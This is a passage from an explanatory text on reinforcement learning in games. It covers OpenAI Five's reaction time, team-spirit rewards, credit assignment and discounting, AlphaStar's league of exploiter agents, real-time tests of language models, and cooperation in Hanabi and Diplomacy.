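Short time steps make searching ahead even harder. Looking ten moves ahead in Go can be enough to see how a local fight ends, but ten decisions in Dota cover only 1.3 seconds. With 8,000 options per decision, there are 64 million ways to choose two actions in a row. A useful search would probably have to compare whole plans, such as retreating to a tower, instead of individual actions. OpenAI Five avoided this search by doing the heavy computation in training, so during a match it needed only one pass through its network per decision.

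### Why thinking has a price

In Go, a player with time on the clock loses nothing by thinking longer about a move. In a dynamic environment, the situation changes while the player thinks. If thinking for t seconds improves the chosen action by g(t), and the changes during those seconds worsen the player's position by c(t), the best thinking time maximizes g(t) − c(t). In Dota, c(t) is close to zero for a hero waiting safely at base but rises steeply for one in a fight, so the best thinking time varies during a match.

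*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) defines a real-time environment by how often it updates. At each update, the environment applies the agent's action if one is ready, and otherwise moves on without it. If updates are far enough apart that the agent always finishes in time, the environment is in effect turn-based. How much the clock matters therefore depends on the agent's speed as well as on the game. OpenAI Five did the same amount of computation for every decision and finished it within one interval, so it never had to choose how long to compute. For its network, Dota was close to a turn-based game in which each action took effect one step late.

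### Reaction time and fairness

That one-step lag largely determined OpenAI Five's reaction time. The system received four frames at a time, and while the network processed them, the engine ran four more. OpenAI Five could therefore respond to a surprising event five to eight frames later (167 to 267 milliseconds), with an average delay of 6.5 frames (217 milliseconds).

In June 2018, OpenAI had reported an average reaction time of 80 milliseconds, and 67 for an earlier program that played one-on-one. Without the lag, the delay would be one to four frames, averaging 83 milliseconds, so the lag probably explains nearly all of the later slowdown. The lag was mainly meant to save computation by letting the game engine and the network run at the same time. OpenAI did want reactions closer to a human's and gave this as one reason for skipping frames, but much of the resemblance to human reaction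 times seems to have been a by-product.

The final system reacted slightly faster on average than a person, who typically takes about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see in a controlled experiment. Berner and colleagues could not find reliable figures for Dota professionals, but thought that people probably react more slowly during a match than in a laboratory. The system's reaction time also didn't depend on what was happening in the game, whereas a person watching one corner of the map can miss an event in another.

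Using game data instead of pixels is harder to defend as fair. OpenAI said that the project was about strategy rather than vision, and that drawing the screen for every training game would have multiplied the computing needed. But the data also gave the network numbers for many things that a human has to judge by eye. For each of the 189 units, the network received the unit's last 16 health readings, covering about two seconds, and its distance and direction from the network's own hero. It also received estimates of when some incoming projectiles would land.

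OpenAI acknowledged that timing an action to the exact frame was trivial for its system but took skill for a person. It argued that such advantages mattered most in one-against-one play, and that even there dozens of professionals had trained with the program and people had learned to adapt to it. Berner and colleagues did not believe the differences significantly biased the comparison with humans, but they did not measure the effect.

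Some evidence supports them. The June 2018 version reacted in 80 milliseconds and read exact health values, which should help with last-hitting (landing the killing blow on a creep to collect its gold) more than with almost anything else. Yet the professional commentator Blitz rated it about average among Dota players at last-hitting. The final version beat OG, the world champions, with reactions nearly three times slower, so speed can't have been the main reason for its success. Exact data may still have helped in close fights, where Berner and colleagues noticed that the system was very good at judging when a badly wounded hero could risk an attack. Nobody knows whether it would have beaten OG using a screen and a mouse.

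### General models against the clock

A general model, meaning a large language or multimodal model trained on broad data instead of one game, can be too slow for a game that does not pause. Many such models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If one thinks for 20 seconds, OpenAI Five would make 150 decisions in that time.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested how well general models cope with games that don't pause. The models saw only the screen and a description of the goals and controls, and replied with commands such as pressing a key for a tenth of a second. The test had ten games from the 1990s, including the shooter *Doom II* and the platform game *Kirby's Dream Land*, and most ran in real time. In a second version, called Lite, three of these games paused while the model worked out its next action.

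The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, completed an average of 0.48% of the full test and 1.6% of the Lite version, in which the game pauses. In both versions, both models got 4.8% of the way through *Kirby's Dream Land* and scored zero in everything else. Their Lite average is higher only because it covers three games instead of ten. Of the seven models tested, only GPT-4o reached a checkpoint with pauses that it had missed without them. Zhang and colleagues saw better play from every model when the game paused, but each model had only one run per game, and the checkpoints were too far apart to register small improvements.

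Besides responding slowly, these models struggled with basic control. In a practice game where they moved a marker through ten mazes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved eight and Gemini 2.5 Pro five. When they had to drag a marker along a path, Claude completed one of ten levels and Gemini none. A person using the same interface finished all the practice games. The models were from early 2025, and their failures at basic control made it hard to measure the effect of the clock.

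Simpler games make the effect easier to see. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) used three: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake, and cooking with a partner. They measured time in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one after another. After a fixed number of tokens, the game advanced one step whether or not the model had chosen an action. They ran each agent 32 times under each condition.

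One agent used R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, to plan several moves ahead. With 32,000 tokens per step it scored 0.92 out of 1, but with 4,000 it scored 0.05. In one game, the snake moved while R1 was still reasoning about the snake's old position, and the snake hit a wall when it followed the finished plan. Another agent used DeepSeek's V3, which answers without long reasoning. It answered in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

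Wen and colleagues then ran both models together. R1 kept planning while V3 chose each action from the latest game state and whatever R1 had written so far. Together they scored 0.90 with the most time and 0.58 with the least. Cutting R1 off when time ran out worked much worse than using V3 alone, because an unfinished chain of reasoning rarely contained a usable action. Having R1 write a small program to play the game helped in the road-crossing game but not in the other two, where good play was harder to write as code.

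All of this was extremely slow by Dota's standards. At the 0.047 seconds per token that Wen and colleagues measured, 4,000 tokens take about three minutes. When they repeated the test with an ordinary clock, they gave the agents six minutes per step, during which OpenAI Five would have made 2,700 decisions. Even then, R1 alone scored 0.12 at crossing the road, compared with 0.88 for the combination. Faster hardware will shorten these times, but a general model that writes thousands of tokens before each action is still far too slow for Dota.

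### Learning when to stop thinking

The combined agent had a fixed division of time between planning and reacting. Schneider and colleagues instead trained a single model to decide when to stop planning and act. They used a small model with four billion parameters and two games, Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger. In the Frogger test, the frog had to cross the traffic and return to its starting square, a task the model had not been trained on. The table gives the percentage of games won at four speeds, with each percentage based on 2,048 games.

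| How the model trained | 400 tokens per step | 200 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game paused while it reasoned | 49.2 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| With a fixed limit on its reasoning | 97.2 | 27.8 | 27.3 | 24.2 |
| Against a running clock that gradually sped up | 94.6 | 91.8 | 88.3 | 69.3 |

Whenever the model trained with pauses lost, it was because a car hit it while it was still reasoning. The model with a fixed limit always acted in time but often stepped in front of a car. Schneider and colleagues' method reduced both kinds of mistake. It trained the model in a game that kept running, showed it each new state while it was still reasoning, and gradually lowered the number of tokens per step from 1,600.

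They added these changes one at a time in Snake. At 50 tokens per step on familiar tasks, training in a running game raised the average reward from 0.02 to 0.55. Showing the model new states while it reasoned then raised it to 0.60, and starting slowly raised it to 0.85. On an unfamiliar Snake task at the same speed, the slow start added only 0.03.

A model that reasons well in a paused game can thus fail completely when the clock runs, and much of this failure comes from how it was trained. That is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one small model and two simple games, with time measured in tokens. The slow start also requires control over the game's speed, and Schneider and colleagues point out that such control isn't available in the physical world.

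### Atari with a real joystick

The programmer John Carmack, who co-created *Doom* and later founded the AI company Keen Technologies, has studied what happens without that control. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), which introduces a talk he gave that year, summarises his complaint that AI research has become too comfortable with turn-based simulations. His team built a robot to play old Atari games on a real screen with a real joystick.

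*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine in which a camera films the screen, a computer chooses an action, and three motors move the joystick and press its button. To measure the delay, the researchers displayed a marker that called for a particular action and timed how long the joystick took to respond. The delay averaged about 165 milliseconds, similar to a human's reaction time, excluding any time a neural network would take to choose the action.

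The agent makes 30 decisions a second, so it sends about five more commands before the first one takes effect. It can't tell from the current image alone whether the joystick is already moving left. The delay hides part of the situation, much as fog does in Dota, so the agent again needs some memory. Javed and colleagues gave their network a running average of its recent actions along with the camera image. The agent also had to learn between images, so it sent each action as soon as it had chosen it, then updated its network before the next image arrived.

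*Research Directions*, Keen Technologies' slides for Carmack's talk, reports that the best agents from simulated Atari performed poorly when the team added a delay, particularly those that learn to predict the result of the action just taken. This makes sense because with a delay of five decisions, the next picture shows the result of an older action. Temporal-difference learning, a simpler method that corrects each estimate of future reward using later ones, tolerated the delay. The slides give no figures, so this is only an experienced team's observation. OpenAI Five coped with its own constant lag by training with a matching delay, but Carmack wanted a more robust solution.

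In addition to the delay, the joystick could trigger unintended actions as it moved from one position to another. The plastic gears in the first motors wore out, and jerky movements wore out the joystick. The agent needed the score in order to learn, and according to the slides, reading it from the screen was the hardest part. The team eventually displayed the reward beside the game as a machine-readable pattern. In Dota, OpenAI could calculate the reward directly from the game's data.

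Despite these problems, the robot learned. Javed and colleagues trained it on six games, four or five times each, for about 145 hours in total without human intervention. Each run lasted only five or six hours, with no pauses and no parallel copies of the game. They also tested policies learned on one robot on another, and found that even small differences between training and use can make play significantly worse. OpenAI Five avoided this problem because it trained and competed in the same game engine.

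## What do teammates and opponents add?

An Atari game follows the same rules however often an agent plays it. In Dota, nine other players are also making choices. An agent has to coordinate with its four teammates, because each player's plan can be sensible and still fail if the plans don't fit together. It also has to face five opponents who look for a way to beat whatever strategy has been working.

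### Five heroes with one network

OpenAI avoided most of the coordination problem by controlling all five heroes with copies of one network and giving the copies nearly identical observations. Each copy had its own memory and an extra input that identified its hero. OpenAI said in 2018 that the copies had no explicit communication channel between them.

The final network gave its five copies a limited way to share information. Before the observations reached the memory, the copies pooled a quarter of their processed input, and for each number in that quarter every copy received the highest of the five values. Berner and colleagues added this step so that a copy could respond to the few inputs that differed between heroes, such as the terrain near a teammate or the teammate's previous action. The pool could therefore give a copy some information about what a teammate had just done, but this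 is far less than discussing a plan.

Five players that share a network don't act quite like a single player, because each copy drew its actions at random separately. Suppose the best plan is for all five heroes to attack together, at the top or bottom of the map with equal probability, so that the enemy can't predict where. A single player controlling all five could decide with one coin toss, but if five copies each toss their own coin, they will all choose the same place only one time in 16 on average. OpenAI Five's copies could still coordinate, because each could see where its teammates were heading and made a new decision 7.5 times a second.

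The copies also needed a reason to help one another. Much of the reward in training, such as the reward for collecting gold, went to the hero that had earned it. Berner and colleagues mixed each hero's own reward with the team's average, using a weight that they called team spirit:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is what hero i earned, ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, τ is the team spirit and rᵢ is the reward the hero receives in training. If one hero earns 10 and the others earn nothing, the average is 2.

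| Team spirit | Hero that earned 10 | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The team's total is 10 in every row. At 0, a hero gains nothing by leaving gold for a stronger teammate, but at 1 it gains from any sacrifice that raises the team's total.

OpenAI wanted heroes to share rewards fully in the end, but full sharing makes it hard to learn which actions helped, because a hero that stands idle while a teammate wins a fight gets the same reward as the teammate. Berner and colleagues therefore started the team spirit weight at 0.3, so that each hero could first learn to fight, and raised it to 1 during training. They later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Its team spirit only reached 0.8, yet it beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. The two training runs differed in other ways too, but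 full sharing was evidently not essential.

The heroes learned to act as a team. As training went on, they increasingly concentrated resources in their strongest members, as human teams do. Berner and colleagues also trained small additional networks to predict from each copy's memory whether its hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. In the first game against OG, these networks predicted several attacks by all five heroes, and all five joined them. When the networks predicted that one or two heroes would not join an attack, those heroes were busy elsewhere on the map.

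OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from every hero's reward. Without this, both teams could have collected plenty of reward by leaving each other alone and killing creeps. If one team earns a total of S and the other S′, then at a team spirit of 1 each hero on the first team receives (S − S′)/5 and each hero on the second receives (S′ − S)/5. Teammates therefore all receive the same reward, and whatever one team gains, the other loses. Since teammates also have nearly identical observations, the game is close to a two-player zero-sum game, which removes much of the difficulty of teamwork between separate minds.

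### Why self-play can go in circles

Strategies can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The strategy game StarCraft II contains many such cycles. Flying units called Void Rays beat Immortals, which can't shoot at aircraft. Immortals beat Stalkers, and Stalkers beat Void Rays.

As in matching pennies, plain self-play can follow such a cycle forever. If the current agent builds Stalkers, training against it favours Immortals, then Void Rays, then Stalkers again. Each version beats the one before it, so the agent seems to improve steadily even though it ends up where it started. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of its StarCraft II program, calls the underlying problem forgetting, meaning that an agent can keep improving against itself while losing the ability to beat its earlier versions.

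OpenAI Five played 20% of its training games against past versions of itself to discourage strategies that work only against the latest version. Suppose a specialised strategy would win 90% of games against the latest version but only 20% against older ones, while a versatile strategy would win 80% against both. If the agent plays only its latest version, the specialised strategy does better. If a fifth of the games are against older versions, the specialised strategy wins 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76% overall, so the versatile one does better. Playing past versions helps only if a versatile strategy exists. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to an agent that has just settled on rock is still paper, even with a fifth of the games against an even mix of older versions.

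OpenAI also varied the game itself. In March 2017, its first one-on-one agent could beat other programs but not people. It began to beat people after OpenAI randomised properties such as the units' health and speed during training. When a test player later found a way to win consistently, OpenAI increased the randomisation and the player started to lose. Random changes to the game can thus give an agent some of the variety it would otherwise need from different opponents.

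### AlphaStar

DeepMind went further with AlphaStar, its StarCraft II system, by training a league of agents, some of which existed only to expose the others' weaknesses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives the full account. The game is played one against one, so it has no teamwork, but each player can command hundreds of units. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

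OpenAI Five started from random play, whereas AlphaStar first learned to imitate people by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. This alone made it better than 84% of ranked humans. Human games also helped with exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it can't yet use them well. Trial and error therefore steers it away from a strategy that might eventually be better. To counter this, Vinyals and colleagues penalised AlphaStar during reinforcement learning for departing from its imitation of human play, and sometimes rewarded it for following a build order from a human game. In a simplified version of the training, an agent reached an Elo rating (a measure of relative strength) of 1,540 with this help and 149 without any human data.

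AlphaStar also had access to hidden information during training. The part of its network that estimated the chance of winning received both players' views of the game. The part that chose actions did not receive the opponent's view, so AlphaStar didn't need it in a real match.

The league had twelve learning agents, four for each of the game's three races, which have different units and buildings.

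| Type of agent | Number | Main opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Each other, all past players, and old rivals they could no longer beat | To beat everyone |
| Main exploiters | 3 | The current main agents | To find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | To find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |

An exploiter could be a poor player in general, as long as it found a weakness. Once a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy of it joined the league. The exploiter was then reset to the human-imitating network and started looking for another weakness. League exploiters were reset a quarter of the time.

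Main agents met past players more often if they tended to lose to them. If w(B) is the agent's win rate against opponent B, the chance of choosing B was

(1 − w(B))ᵖ / Σ (1 − w(C))ᵖ,

where the sum runs over all candidates C, and a higher p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. With p = 1 and three candidates that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it plays them in about 7%, 33% and 60% of games. An older method, fictitious self-play, chooses all past versions equally often. It provably approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but it wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats, and a rare but effective counter-strategy has little influence on the average.

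Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in simplified training runs. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 reached by an even mix of self-play and games against difficult past players. But its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the mix. An agent can therefore have a good rating despite having forgotten a lot. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The full training took 44 days and created almost 900 players.

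DeepMind took advice from the professional player Dario Wünsch on how to limit AlphaStar's play. Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map to see details, and these movements counted towards a limit of 22 actions in five seconds. Each action came about 110 milliseconds after the observation it was based on. AlphaStar also decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes several seconds later, so it could be slow to notice a surprise. It kept some advantages, such as the ability to select units anywhere on the map. Raising the action limit made agents in the simplified runs weaker, so faster play was not the key to AlphaStar's strength. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that those agents put more effort into refining small fights than into learning different strategies.

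AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. It reached Grandmaster level, the highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server. OpenAI Five beat stronger opponents, the world champions, but with only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes, whereas AlphaStar played the game without simplified rules, on four maps. Playing anonymously also protected AlphaStar from opponents who might have studied it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether people could learn to exploit it through repeated play. A few teams learned to exploit OpenAI Five this way. The professional player Grzegorz Komincz said that he could still spot some weaknesses in AlphaStar.

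*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later improved the league by giving exploiters specific goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses, and by training agents to model their opponents.

### How common are cycles?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that both Go and Dota contain extremely long cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each strategy begins by encoding an identification number in its moves. Once both players have read each other's number, they look up who should win in a shared list and play to produce that result. The list can contain any pattern, including a cycle through every strategy. If each player can send n bits while either side can still win, there is room for 2ⁿ strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 47, Go at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰,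 and ten minutes of Dota at least 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰. But nobody would play these strategies seriously, since half of each game is spent losing on purpose or letting the opponent do so.

For training, it matters more where cycles occur among strategies that try to win. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that the strategies in games people enjoy form a shape like a spinning top. Its height represents skill, and its width the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at low to middling skill, where many styles of play have different strengths and weaknesses, and narrows towards the best play.

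They found this shape in nine games, using around a thousand programs of varying strength for most of them. The games included Connect Four, Go on a 3 by 3 board, and StarCraft II, for which they used AlphaStar's league. For Dota, they gave only the theoretical argument. They also simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, but populations above a certain size almost always reached the best ones. This supports training against a varied set of opponents, whether past versions or exploiters.

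Games between people show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in online chess games, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in over 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. *JiangJun* counted three-strategy cycles and found the most at win rates between 0.4 and 0.6, but arithmetic partly explains this result. A strategy in a cycle must beat one opponent and lose to another. A strategy that beats a share w of N others has at most w(1 − w)N² such pairs of opponents, which is highest at w = 0.5, so strategies near the top would tend to be in fewer cycles in any game. Arithmetic is probably not the whole explanation, because the chess study also found the pattern by sorting strategies into layers of similar strength. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) called the original spinning-top paper borderline and doubted that anyone could predict whether its ideas would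 lead to useful methods, but accepted it for its new perspective.

If the spinning-top shape is right, imitating humans let AlphaStar start above the widest part. OpenAI Five started from random play and got past the widest part with a simpler remedy. It isn't clear why this was enough. Randomising heroes and items may have provided enough variety, or the pool of 17 heroes may have left fewer strategies to cycle through.

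### Teammates who are strangers

Self-play suits two-player zero-sum games because an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. In cooperative games, a strategy that works with one partner may fail with another. Driving on the left and driving on the right both work if everyone does the same, but a driver who learned on the left is dangerous where everyone else learned on the right. An agent trained with copies of itself can likewise settle on habits that no other partner shares.

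In Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, teammates need to interpret clues the same way. They try to lay down cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. They can see everyone's cards except their own, and can communicate only through a limited supply of clues about colour or number. Depending on the convention, a clue about red cards might mean "play this now" or "keep this for later". Specialised agents trained by self-play score about 24 in two-player games, but do much worse with unfamiliar partners.

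*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 general language models from 2025 or earlier at Hanabi. In the main test, each team consisted of separate copies of the same model. Models that reason at length before answering generally scored above 13, and the others below 10. The best averaged about 15 to 18, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players.

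Part of the models' difficulty was in using the information they had. In one version of the test, the prompt listed which cards each player could still be holding and included strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities before moving. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini scored 2.7 points higher on average with this prompt, but nearly all the models that don't reason at length scored lower. Scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 for DeepSeek's R1 in two-player games, whereas an earlier benchmark had reported 6.

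General models coped better with unfamiliar partners than specialised agents did. When Ramesh and colleagues put different models in a team, the team scored between what the weaker and stronger models scored when teamed with copies of themselves. One possible reason is that the models learned similar conventions from human writing. That might also help them cooperate with people, but their partners here were all language models.

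In April 2019, OpenAI staged a match between two mixed teams, each with two human players and copies of OpenAI Five controlling the other heroes. The system had trained only with copies of itself, and OpenAI was surprised by how well the mixed teams worked. The human players said they felt supported by their teammates. One of them, the commentator Sheever, said a bot had sacrificed its hero to help her with a move that turned out to be a mistake. The bot may have supported her out of habit, because every teammate it had in training was as good as it was.

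OpenAI published no measurements of this cooperation, and a match between two mixed teams can't provide any, because one team had to win however well either cooperated. A better test would compare the mixed team's results with those of five copies, allowing for the skill of the humans. Playing with an unfamiliar partner might be easier in Dota than in Hanabi, because a teammate's movements are visible and a hero that fights well is useful even to a partner with different habits, while a misunderstood clue in Hanabi can ruin a good hand.

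### When interests only partly align

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them all at once. Two players can gain by working together against a third, but they are also competing with each other to win, and nothing forces either to keep a promise. A player has to judge whom to trust and persuade others to cooperate, which OpenAI Five never had to do.

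Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing program that Meta presented in 2022, combined a language model for negotiating with a planner that predicted the other players' moves. It relied on records of human games because self-play alone could have led to strong play that made no sense to human partners. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. So machines can do well when players' interests partly align and partly conflict, but Cicero needed human data and a planner built for Diplomacy.

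Most real tasks resemble Diplomacy, or a Dota team that includes strangers, more than five copies of one AI playing against five opponents. A shopkeeper, for example, deals with staff, suppliers and customers whose interests only partly overlap with the shop's. In some tasks, such as blocking spam or detecting fraud, one side does try to defeat the other, and a league of exploiters might be useful.

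OpenAI's zero-sum reward would work badly in the shop. Suppose a supplier can produce a bottle of milk for 60 pence and the shop can sell it for a pound. Any price between the two leaves both better off. At 90 pence, the shop makes 10 pence and the supplier makes 30. An agent that subtracts the supplier's gain from its own would count this as a loss of 20 pence and refuse the deal, leaving the shop with no milk to sell. It would refuse any other price above 80 pence for the same reason.

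## How can an agent learn from a match of 20,000 decisions?

Team spirit determines how five heroes share a reward, but not which of their actions earned it. A match of Dota ends in a win or a loss after each hero has made about 20,000 decisions. Both teams make good and bad decisions along the way, so the result alone doesn't show which actions deserve credit or blame. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

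Averaging over many matches would solve the problem in principle, but far too slowly. Suppose helping a teammate at a certain moment, instead of collecting gold, raises the chance of winning from 50% to 50.1%. An agent that only counted wins would need about two million matches with each choice to distinguish the difference clearly from luck. The problem is smaller in Go, where a game has far fewer moves and a program can search ahead.

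### Learning before the match ends

OpenAI Five didn't wait for the verdict. At every decision, its network estimated the total reward still to come, known as the value of the situation, and training compared each action with this estimate. Suppose the network expects a total of 4. The hero kills a creep for a reward of 0.4, and the network now expects 3.9 more. The total has risen to 4.3, so things went 0.3 better than expected. In symbols, the surprise at step t is

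δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ,

where r is the reward, V is the value estimate and γ (gamma) is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less.

A single surprise is unreliable, because the value estimates contain errors and most actions take a while to have an effect. Training therefore also credits an action with the surprises that follow it. Their weighted sum is the action's advantage:

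Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Berner and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so each surprise counts about 5% less than the one before it, and 98% of the weight falls in the ten seconds after the action.

Plans in Dota last much longer than ten seconds, but the value estimates can carry information further back. Suppose that destroying a certain tower pays off five minutes later. The network first learns that situations just before the payoff are valuable. Reaching one of those situations is then better than the network had estimated, so it raises its estimates for the situations that lead there. Over many matches, the higher value spreads back to the moment when the tower falls. From then on, an action that helps destroy the tower gets credit within seconds.

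The next step is to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A large change is risky, because the advantages describe how the old policy played and may be wrong for a very different one. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps the changes small. If q is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

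min(qA, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where "clip" replaces any q below 0.8 with 0.8 and any q above 1.2 with 1.2. If a good action had a probability of 10%, PPO gains nothing by raising it above 12% in the same round. OpenAI Five went through more than 220,000 versions of its network, so small changes could add up to a large one.

The machines that played the matches sent their data every 256 decisions, or 34 seconds of play, then continued the same match with the newest version of the network. Other machines averaged each update over as many as three million decisions and published a new version about once a minute. Early in the project, OpenAI collected whole matches before learning from them, but by then the data could be hours old, and the resulting updates were often useless or destructive.

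In June 2018 the writer gwern wondered whether stale data was holding the system back. Berner and colleagues later measured the effect in small training runs. Data from about eight versions earlier, a lag of a few minutes, slowed learning significantly. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. The method therefore needed a constant supply of fresh matches, which is practical in few settings other than a simulator.

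### How far ahead rewards count

The number γ is called the discount factor. A reward that arrives k decisions from now counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. Berner and colleagues convert this into a horizon in game time,

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9997, H is 0.133 / 0.0003, or 443 seconds, which is about 7.4 minutes. In its 2018 announcement, OpenAI described the same setting as a half-life of five minutes.

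The weight of a reward falls to half when it is about 5 minutes away (the half-life) and to 37%, or 1/e, when it is 7.4 minutes away (the horizon). The half-life is always about 0.69 times the horizon, because the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69. The horizon is also the sum of all the weights, since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ). A steady reward that lasted forever would therefore be worth as much as 7.4 minutes of the same reward without discounting. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but with less weight.

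| Setting | γ | Horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 5 minutes away | 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the June 2018 training run | 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 1% | Almost 0 |
| End of that run | 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 51% | 0.2% |
| Final OpenAI Five | 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 70% | 4% |
| Test with a reward only for winning | 0.99996 | 1 hour | 42 minutes | 92% | 47% |

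These horizons were long for the time. According to OpenAI, the longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second. The drawback of a long horizon is that more later events count towards an action's score, and most of them have nothing to do with the action. OpenAI therefore started with a short horizon and lengthened it as the agent improved.

To test whether longer horizons helped, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several other horizons. Longer horizons gave a higher win rate against the original agent, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, but with diminishing returns. They concluded that the training could assign credit accurately over such periods. Going beyond six minutes was evidently not essential, since Rerun had a six-minute horizon when it overtook OpenAI Five.

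A long horizon doesn't prove that the agent plans that far ahead, because a habit can help the agent minutes later without any plan. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for plans more directly in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*. They used the small networks that had predicted the team's attacks on buildings, and found evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Predictions reached further ahead as training went on. In the second match against OG, the predicted attack on a tower disappeared when an enemy hero arrived to defend it. This suggests that OpenAI Five made plans lasting about a minute and changed them when necessary, although such a prediction can also come true because the state of the match makes an attack likely.

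### Rewards along the way

OpenAI made credit assignment much easier by rewarding progress as well as victory, a technique called reward shaping. The team chose the rewards at the start of the project from its own knowledge of Dota and made only minor changes later. This is a selection:

| Event | Reward | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying one of the enemy's barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
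| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Killing a creep, including the gold and experience | About 0.4 | The hero that killed it |
| Collecting 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that collected it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |

OpenAI then shrank every reward except the one for winning as the match went on, multiplying it by 0.6 for every ten minutes of game time. Heroes grow so powerful during a match that most of the reward would otherwise have come near the end, and the agent would have neglected the beginning.

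Early in a long match, the smaller rewards still far outweighed victory. With the final horizon of 14 minutes, discounting reduced the reward for a win 45 minutes away from 5 to about 0.2 for each hero (5 × 0.04). Killing a creep gave a reward of about 0.4, or 0.08 for each hero when the team shared it fully, so that win counted about as much as killing two or three creeps.

The rewards built in what experienced players know about how to win: collect gold, stay alive and destroy towers. The agent still had to learn how to do these things and when to give up one for another. Hand-written scripts built in more human knowledge by choosing which items to buy and the order in which heroes improved their abilities. Saving up for the right item is one of the longer-term decisions in Dota, so the scripts removed some of the hardest credit assignment from the problem.

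Shaping can also change the agent's goal. A safe form of shaping gives the agent a bonus for reaching a good situation and takes it back when the agent leaves, so the bonuses can't make a worse policy look better. OpenAI followed this rule only loosely. For example, a hero kept its reward for gold even after losing the gold. Berner and colleagues thought the rewards had probably influenced the system's style of play.

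OpenAI tested how much the shaping mattered by training a one-on-one agent with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. This agent learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress levelled off for a time midway through training. It reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating of playing strength, which OpenAI described as semi-professional level. OpenAI's best one-on-one agent reached 90.

Berner and colleagues later repeated the test with five heroes on each side and a horizon of one hour. On their separate five-a-side scale, random play scores 0, a simple scripted program that beats beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scores 254. The agent with no intermediate rewards reached 155. It played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end, when the heroes' actions are easier to connect to the result because it comes sooner. This was a small training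 run, so a larger one might score higher. The test shows that an agent can learn to play Dota from the final result alone, but it needs many more matches to do so.

### Did long matches need a hierarchy of plans?

Before the project, OpenAI and many other researchers believed that games as long as Dota would require new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. With this method, an agent chooses among larger units of behaviour, such as "attack the middle tower", and a lower-level policy carries them out. If each unit lasted 30 seconds, a 45-minute match would take 90 high-level choices, fewer than the number of moves in a game of Go.

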